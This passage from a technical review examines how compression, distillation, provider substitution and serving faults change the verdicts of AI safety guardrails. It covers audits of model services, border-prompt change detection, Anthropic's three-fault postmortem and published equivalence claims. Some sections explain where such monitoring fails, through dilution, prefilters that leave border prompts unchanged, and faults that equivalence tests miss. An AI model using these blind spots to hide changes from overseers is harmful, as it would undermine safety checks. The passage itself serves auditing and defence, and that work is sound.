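Making the policy more lenient has by far the largest effect, as expected. More surprisingly, compressing a small model can change about as many decisions as replacing one guardrail with another. Guardrails with similar detection rates can also catch different prompts. Waibl and colleagues found that Ministral 3B and PolyGuard both caught 92.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts, but each caught about 45 that the other missed. The two would still pass an equivalence test on detection rates with a 2-point margin.

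None of these rates predicts how many verdicts would change on a company's own traffic, because that depends on how many prompts are borderline. In one conversion of DeiT, 3.65% of decisions changed, and 84% of those changes were in the tenth of images with the smallest margins. Decisions therefore changed for about 31% of images in that tenth and 0.65% of the rest. If a converted guardrail behaved the same way and only 1% of its traffic was that close to the threshold, about 1% of verdicts would change. If borderline prompts from attackers made up half of the traffic, about 16% would change.

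## Audits of live services and of published equivalence claims

Unlike Rane and the other experimenters, who knew what they had changed, a team that rents a guardrail from another company sees only the verdicts and usually doesn't know whether anything has changed. Gao and colleagues designed their kernel test for customers of language model services, who have the same problem, and used it to audit nine companies in the summer of 2024.

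### Eleven of 31 Llama services

Gao and colleagues' kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They first tried the test on five open models that they had altered in known ways. Each model continued 25 passages from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per passage, the test's median power was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions. A watermark biases the choice of words so that software can recognize the text later. The test was much weaker at distinguishing a 16-bit version, fp16, from the full-precision original. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test passages came from Wikipedia. A vendor that retrains a guardrail to catch one kind of attack may therefore change its behavior on others.

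The power figure doesn't carry over to a guardrail that answers in one word, which gives the kernel only one position to compare.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted both full precision and fp16 as genuine, so a service failed only if its answers differed from both references at the 1% level in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven services failed, far more than chance would explain, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon. Three of the eleven passed on the Wikipedia passages and failed only on coding or chat prompts, so an audit of a guardrail should use prompts like the ones its users send.

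A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The services returned text instead of tokens, so the audit had to compare characters, which lowers the power. In simulations with characters, the test caught a complete swap between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B only 76% of the time. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, and all its services passed. (One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, as the paper notes.)

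These results describe the services as they were in 2024, and one of the nine companies, Anyscale, withdrew its own that August. Many later audits test relays, which resell access to many companies' models through one interface. *KBF* (2026), for example, evaluates its test on 16 commercial services before applying it to relays. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) first tests whether a relay's answers fit the advertised model, then tries to identify any substitute and estimate how often the relay uses it.

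### Causes and consequences

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B answers seemed less varied than the genuine model's. A lower temperature would have that effect, but other changes could too. The estimated distance from the genuine model was 0.03, about the same as the distance between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but even a distance that large doesn't prove that a provider has swapped the model.

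*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperature, default instructions and serving software, usually without documenting them. An audit that compares a service with a single reference setup confuses these choices with substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) excludes changes in temperature and reasoning effort from its audit, because a provider that bills by the token makes no extra profit from them.

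That makes sense for a customer who suspects fraud, but a guardrail team cares about changes in blocking even when nobody profits from them. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, for example, raises the chance of blocking the question about picking a shed lock from 60% to 69%. The team should therefore compare the service with the setup it originally approved, not with every setup an honest provider might use.

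The consequences of a difference are just as hard to infer from a test like this. On coding problems, where software can grade the answers, the distance between two services explained only 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were. Some pairs were far apart but about equally accurate, because both services failed most of the problems but in different ways. Gao and colleagues didn't measure safety, and accuracy is a poor substitute for it. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and compression method and found that stable quality scores were not a reliable sign of stable safety. After a failed test, a guardrail team still has to run harmful and harmless prompts to find out which errors have become more common.

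A provider may also use a substitute for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls this dilution and writes the service's output distribution as

$$Q_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R$$

where *P* is the genuine model's distribution, *R* is the substitute's, and ε is the share of requests that the substitute answers. For a guardrail, dilution multiplies every per-prompt difference by ε. If the substitute is 50 points less likely to block a prompt but handles only 10% of requests, the difference is 5 points. Detecting it on that prompt takes roughly 100 times as many runs as detecting a full substitution, because the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the difference.

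### Prompts on the border

Gao and colleagues' test takes hundreds of answers, which gets expensive if a team repeats it every hour. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) reduce the cost by choosing prompts on which a tiny change in the model has a large effect. On these prompts, which they call border inputs, two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

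Suppose a guardrail draws its verdict at temperature *T* and the logit of "unsafe" exceeds that of "safe" by *g*. The probability of a block is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). Chauvin and colleagues derive a signal-to-noise ratio for detecting small changes in a model, and with only two possible words, its square is proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

The number of runs needed to detect a given small change is inversely proportional to this quantity. Here are its values for a tied prompt and for the shed question, which has a gap of 0.4:

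| Temperature | Tied prompt | Shed question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 1.8 |
| 0.02 | 625 | 0.000005 |

At temperature 1, the two prompts are about equally useful. Near temperature zero, the guardrail almost always blocks the shed question, even after a small change in the logits. On the tied prompt, the same change can turn an even mix of verdicts into a single verdict every time.

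In theory, exact ties should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ones they find to rounding and to variation that servers introduce between runs. They send each candidate prompt three times at the lowest available temperature and keep it as a border input if the answers differ, which happens 75% of the time when two tokens are evenly tied. They then run five border inputs 50 times each for reference, and later check each one with three more runs. An unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same answer three times on one evenly tied prompt, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all five, so fifteen short requests can be enough to reveal a change.

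Chauvin and colleagues tested this on nine open models, which they altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. They measured the chance that an altered model would look more suspicious than an unaltered one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Their method reached 90% at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Gao and colleagues' test, run at temperature zero, reached 61% at about the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 88%. The claim of one-thirtieth of the cost comes from comparing $2.20 with $67. Chauvin and colleagues' method still scored 87% on models altered by a single step of fine-tuning.

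They then searched 131 commercial services, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found border inputs on 78% of the services. The sample leaves out expensive models. In a separate trial, they checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for an old 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. Two others may have been similar substitutions of a DeepSeek model. The paper doesn't explain the other five.

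A guardrail's border inputs are the prompts on which its verdict varies between runs. The team can find them by sending each candidate three times and keeping those that get both verdicts. The chance of both verdicts in three runs is 3p(1 − p), which is 1.5 times the self-disagreement. If two runs of a guardrail disagree on 2.5% of prompts, the team keeps about one candidate in 27, so finding five border inputs takes about 400 runs. For a guardrail as steady as Llama Guard 4, with an estimated self-disagreement of 0.1%, it takes about 10,000 runs. Starting with questions like the one about the shed should reduce the number of runs.

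The team will probably have to repeat the search for border inputs after it replaces the guardrail. Chauvin and colleagues found that services tend to share border inputs when they run the same model, but share very few when they run different models. Their inputs were single tokens with no real meaning, however, and an ambiguous request might well be a border input for two different guardrails.

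An alarm from border prompts is a reason to run an equivalence test, but it doesn't show that the guardrail has become worse, because even a new graphics chip can set one off. Getting no alarm doesn't prove equivalence either. For example, if the vendor starts checking prompts against a list of banned phrases before they reach the model, border prompts without those phrases will get the same verdicts as before.

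### Three faults at Anthropic

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in unusual detail changes that the company's own checks missed. Anthropic's incident page *Model output quality* (2025) dates the postmortem to 17 September 2025.

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic began to fix the routing on 4 September.

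Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, but none of these revealed the problem. The company blames noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hid the damage. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

One of the faults sometimes made the software discard the most probable token. A guardrail that answers in one word can't correct such a mistake later in its output. Even if it gave "unsafe" a probability of 99%, its verdict would be "safe" when the fault occurred. This kind of fault can flip any verdict, whereas compression mostly flips those near the threshold. The fault was also hard to reproduce, because it depended on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

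Border prompts would not have helped much. A tied prompt already produces both verdicts, so an occasional discarded token changes little. The routing error would also have been hard to see. If 16% of requests went to servers that always blocked a tied prompt, its block rate would rise from 50% to 58%. In their 23-day trial, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only when the average shift exceeded 50 points and lasted at least four days. A team that monitors border prompts should therefore add some plainly harmful prompts that the guardrail has always blocked, and investigate any that get through.

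An equivalence test on block rates could have passed too. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, it could have moved the overall block rate by at most 0.8 points, well inside a 2-point margin. But the harm was uneven because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". A user whose request reached the wrong server would probably reach it again with the next one, so the fault could have affected most of a conversation for a few customers. Exposure also depended on the route. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, so customers of Anthropic's own service could have learned very little from an audit through Amazon.

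Anthropic could identify the causes because it had the code and the server records. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

### Five changed answers for each point of difference

Teams choosing a compressed model often rely on published claims that compression made no real difference. Singh examined the evidence behind such claims by collecting public per-question results from 1,707 comparisons, each between one compressed model and its original on one test.

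In the median comparison, 12% of questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, because most of these changes cancelled out. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right.

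The ratio of about five depends partly on the size of the test, so it isn't a fixed property of compression. If 12% of answers changed in random directions, the typical ratio would be about 7 with 200 questions and about 16 with 1,000. The comparisons also aren't a representative sample, because most come from volunteers' compressed versions of models from 2023 and the rest come from one vendor's releases. The median share of changed answers was only 4.8% in the vendor's releases, but the ratio was nearly the same.

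Singh also ran an equivalence test with a 2-point margin on each comparison. Of the older comparisons, 5% passed, and McNemar's test found a significant difference in 27%. Of the vendor's comparisons, 17% passed, and McNemar's test found a significant difference in 6%. The remaining 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the vendor's showed neither equivalence nor a difference, so most of these tests were too small to establish either.

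Singh then audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original or nearly so. They came from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None came with a margin declared in advance or with question-by-question results for the tests it relied on. Ten were stated only in words such as "negligible", and the other six gave numerical results.

Singh couldn't assess five of the claims because too little information was reported. By Singh's calculation, ten of the other eleven were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin. The exception, from the paper that introduced the popular compression method GPTQ, was based on 1,838 questions when 2,010 were required. But Singh's sample-size formula uses the wrong multiplier, and correcting it raises that requirement to about 2,780. Some of the other ten might also fall short after the correction. Singh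 doesn't call any of the claims false, and many may be true, but readers can't check them.

Singh compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, by using each to compress four models to 4 bits. Both methods use sample texts to decide how to round the weights. Singh ran both methods with the same five samples of text and scored the compressed models on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method was more accurate depended on the sample. Averaging over the five samples made the ranking much steadier in most cases.

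The two methods often had similar accuracy but disagreed on many questions. For one Qwen model on school mathematics, their average accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but they differed in correctness on 17.7% of questions. At that rate of disagreement, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 3,800 questions, and Singh used 1,000. A team that compares two compressed guardrails using a single build of each could easily choose one that scored higher by chance.

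Scoring can affect results more than compression does. In a side study, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy on the same text rose from 23% to 57%. A guardrail team should therefore use the same code to extract verdicts from both versions, or at least test the extraction code separately.

### Claims about guardrail models

None of Singh's comparisons involved a guardrail, but developers make similar claims about guardrails. In 2024, Meta released a compressed version of its smallest Llama Guard. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) describe the compressed model's moderation scores as "comparable or superior" to those of the uncompressed model, which is about seven times larger. They compare F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts that the guardrail blocks with the share of its blocks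 that are correct.

In English, compression raised the F1 score from 0.899 to 0.904 and lowered the false alarm rate on harmless texts from 9.0% to 8.4%. But it raised the false alarm rate from 1.2% to 7.2% in French and from 6% to 13.5% in German. Across the eight languages other than English, the paper's results show the same false alarm rate in two and a higher one in six, although its introduction says that the compressed version has a better F1 score and false alarm rate in five of them.

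An F1 score can hide a change like this because it combines two kinds of error. *Exstill* (2026) describes two guardrails whose average F1 scores differ by about one point. On a set of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, one blocks 9.8% and the other 20.0%.

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports that compressing the guardrail preserved "over 98% of benchmark accuracy". The paper gives no scores for the uncompressed version, so readers can't tell what the 98% refers to. If accuracy was 90% before compression, keeping 98% of it would lower accuracy to 88.2% and increase errors by 18%.

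Other developers train a small guardrail to imitate a large one, a process called distillation. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a 0.6-billion-parameter model that "inherits" the strong performance of its 8-billion-parameter teacher. The training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's output probabilities are from the teacher's. The KL divergence could also support a claim of equivalence. If the guardrails draw their verdicts at temperature 1, the squared per-prompt difference is at most half the KL divergence. An average divergence of 0.02 on fresh prompts would therefore keep the average squared difference at or below 0.01, the limit for a 10-point margin.

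Another common claim is that one guardrail "keeps pace" with another. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* makes this claim about a small classifier and a much larger reasoning guardrail. But when both had to keep false alarms very low, the classifier caught far more of the harmful texts, so the two aren't interchangeable.

The most carefully reported claim comes from Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They trained several small guardrails to imitate Llama Guard 3 8B, tested them on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, and reported a confidence interval for each main score. They conclude from overlapping intervals that the small models match the large one on the 3,000 harmful prompts that are adversarial.

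| Source | Claim | Prompts | Margin | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorov and colleagues | "Comparable or superior" | Not stated | None | None |
| Wang and Li | Over 98% of accuracy kept | Not stated | None | None |
| Cruz Filho and colleagues | Match on adversarial text | 3,000 | None | None |

Overlapping intervals don't show equivalence. Like the old rule for generic drugs, this one is easier to satisfy with a smaller test.

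The totals that Cruz Filho and colleagues report allow a better check. Over all the harmful prompts, Llama Guard blocked 4,241 and a student based on a small Qwen model blocked 4,078, a drop of 2.8 points, which is outside a 2-point margin. The drop is also statistically significant no matter which prompts each model blocked, because McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.004 even if the models disagreed on 3,203 prompts, the most these totals allow. The test treats the prompts as independent, an assumption that near-duplicate attacks would weaken. The claim of a match concerns how well the models identify categories of harm on one part of the test, so it doesn't contradict this result. But a team that read only the claim could easily expect the student to block as many attacks as its teacher.

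On the harmless prompts, the same student raised 23 false alarms and Llama Guard raised 29. Whether that is a real improvement depends on how the false alarms overlap. If all 23 of the student's were also among Llama Guard's 29, the exact p-value would be 0.03. If the two models shared no false alarms, it would be at least 0.4. A reader could tell which case holds from a file of each model's verdicts on the 600 prompts, but not from the totals alone.
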